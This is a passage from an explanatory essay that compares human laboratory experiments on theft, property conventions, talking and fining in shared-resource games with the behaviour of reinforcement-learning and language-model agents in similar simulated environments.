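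The most valuable food was therefore scarcest where people attacked least. Those players could earn as much from grass, so a pirate took little that they needed. Calling the outsider a pirate may have encouraged attacks, but both worlds used the same label, so it cannot explain why attacks differed between them. The experiment covers only hostility towards an outsider, not fights among the players.

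### Turning theft into trade

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson studied a game in which people could rob one another without risk or expense. According to Wilson's account, each of eight players had a field that produced red and blue goods, and a house. At the end of each period, players earned cash for the goods in their houses. A player working alone could earn 26 or 30 cents per period, while two who specialised and traded could earn 80 and 90 cents.

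The instructions did not mention that goods could be moved into or out of other people's houses and fields, so players had to discover both trade and theft. They could chat at any time during the 67 minutes, and the chat window recorded in red each time someone took another player's goods. Some groups prospered and others failed badly. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found that players came to respect property when they organised themselves, understood the gains from trade, persuaded the rest that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then acted accordingly. Giving players private means of protecting their goods made results worse on average.

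In one session, three players begged a fourth to stop stealing from them, without success. The thief told them to chill out because it was "just a game", while one victim kept repeating that it was "real money".

These players had a stronger reason for peace than most agents in survival games. A trading pair could earn 170 cents per period, compared with 56 cents for two people working alone, so a thief who drove away a trading partner gave up a large income. In Gathering, by contrast, a rival produces nothing the other player could want.

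*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2010) compared people directly with artificial agents in an economy of this kind. The agents were simple programs that returned favours and kept changes in behaviour that raised their earnings. Kimbrough adjusted them until they behaved as people did in a version without theft, then used them to predict what people would do when theft was possible.

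The prediction failed, because in five of the six sessions people invented a convention that the agents did not have. Kimbrough calls it "mutual taking". According to Wilson, the rule was that players could take goods from fields but not from houses. Taking, which had been theft, became a way to trade, since a player could leave goods in the field for a partner to collect and collect the partner's goods in return. When Kimbrough made this convention available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people.

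The agents therefore needed an idea that the people had come up with in conversation, not a stronger wish to cooperate. Neural networks trained from random play probably have the same limitation, since they can find such a convention only by chance. Language-model agents may not, because they can propose rules in words, as the agents in Rehm's fishery did.

People also turned away from theft in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018). Players' supplies ran high and low at different times, and they could give resources away, try to take them from others, or resist others' attempts at a cost to both sides. Many began by taking, but over time they shifted to voluntarily giving to each other, which the instructions had not suggested.

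However, starting without enforced property rights can make it harder for players to cooperate later. In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, players in three separate villages needed a network of traders to import a good. Those who had earlier played without them were less able to build this network.

### Talking and fining

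People do not always find a good rule, even when everyone would gain from one. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen et al. (2010) tested two remedies in a game much like Commons Harvest. In each of 33 groups, five people moved around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. A cell was more likely to refill if other tokens were nearby. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens, and a group that harvested as well as possible could collect about 665.

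Every group played six periods. In three of them, players could exchange text messages beforehand, fine one another during play, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. A fine took 2 tokens from the target and 1 from the player who imposed it. About half of the groups began with the periods that allowed messages or fines, and the rest began with the periods that didn't.

The next table shows the number of tokens a group is expected to collect per period, calculated from the statistical model Janssen and colleagues fitted to their results. It applies to groups that began with three periods without talking or fining.

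| What players could do | Tokens per period |
|---|---|
| Neither | 279 |
| Fine | 276 |
| Talk | 424 |
| Talk and fine | 416 |

When players could neither talk nor fine each other, groups that were new to the game stripped the grid in about 90 seconds and had nothing left to collect for the rest of the period. Talking raised the harvest by about half. Players used it to agree on when and where to collect, and often waited a set time while the tokens grew back. Fines made almost no difference in the model, but in a before-and-after comparison, earnings fell significantly when players gained the power to fine.

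The fines were too few to explain this. Players who could not talk imposed about three per period, which removed only about 9 tokens from the group. The problem was that players who were fined without explanation went on playing like everyone else. They could not tell whether the offence was collecting too fast, collecting in the wrong place or something else. When players had talked beforehand, those who were fined collected more slowly.

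The effect of talking also lasted longer. Groups that had talked in the first three periods kept doing well after they could no longer talk. Groups that could both talk and fine did worse once they lost both options, but only if they had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suggest that fining erodes players' agreements.

In Perolat and colleagues' commons, by contrast, punishment worked without communication. A hit from the beam stopped an agent from picking apples for 2.5 percent of the episode. This was no harsher than a fine of 2 tokens, which was between 3 and 4 percent of what a player typically collected in a period. But a fined player could go on collecting tokens, so a fine helps only if the player learns from it.

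Fear of revenge also kept people from fining others. Players who could not talk often gave this reason, although fined players struck back only 13 percent of the time. When players could talk, the figure was 9 percent, and they no longer mentioned this fear.

The evidence on communication among language-model agents is more mixed. Shared notes seemed to reduce theft in *TerraLingua*, but discussion used up scarce energy in *The Energy Society*. Janssen's players did not face that problem because they talked between periods, when talking used neither tokens nor harvesting time.

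### Norms, death and practice

People come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience with property. Across four experiments with 480 players, Wilson counted 397 uses of "steal" and related forms in about 175,000 words of chat, although the instructions had described moving the goods in neutral terms. That is about 50 times the rate for "steal" in ordinary American English. Wilson accepts that the players live in a world with secure property, but argues that this doesn't explain why they use the word in one situation and not another. In a further experiment, players could resell a good that someone else had produced without taking it away from the producer. Only one person objected, and nobody wrote "steal" in more than 5,000 words of chat, compared with about 12 uses expected at the rate in the other experiments.

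The rules of conversation may also have made the groups look more peaceful. Wilson's players would forfeit all their earnings if they made threats, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people could keep the peace by deterrence. Players sometimes came close to deterrence, though. In one whaling session, the others agreed to steal only from a player who had boasted of being "the master" at it, and they kept to this.

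Human players don't starve in these games, and someone who lost everything in the theft experiments still went home with $7 for showing up. The ownership convention depends on a latecomer having more to lose from a fight than the food is worth. In the Hawk-Dove example, a latecomer that challenges the owner loses 4 units on average. But if it is starving and the food is worth 30 units to it, it gains an average of (30 − 20)/2 = 5 units by challenging and nothing by giving way. People might also stop respecting ownership if they were starving, but researchers cannot ethically test this by starving them.

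People also get much less practice than the agents. Janssen's groups played six periods, while the agents in Gathering trained for 40 million steps. Perolat and colleagues' agents took about 1,500 episodes to start fighting over apples, so an experiment as short as the human ones would have ended before the fighting began.
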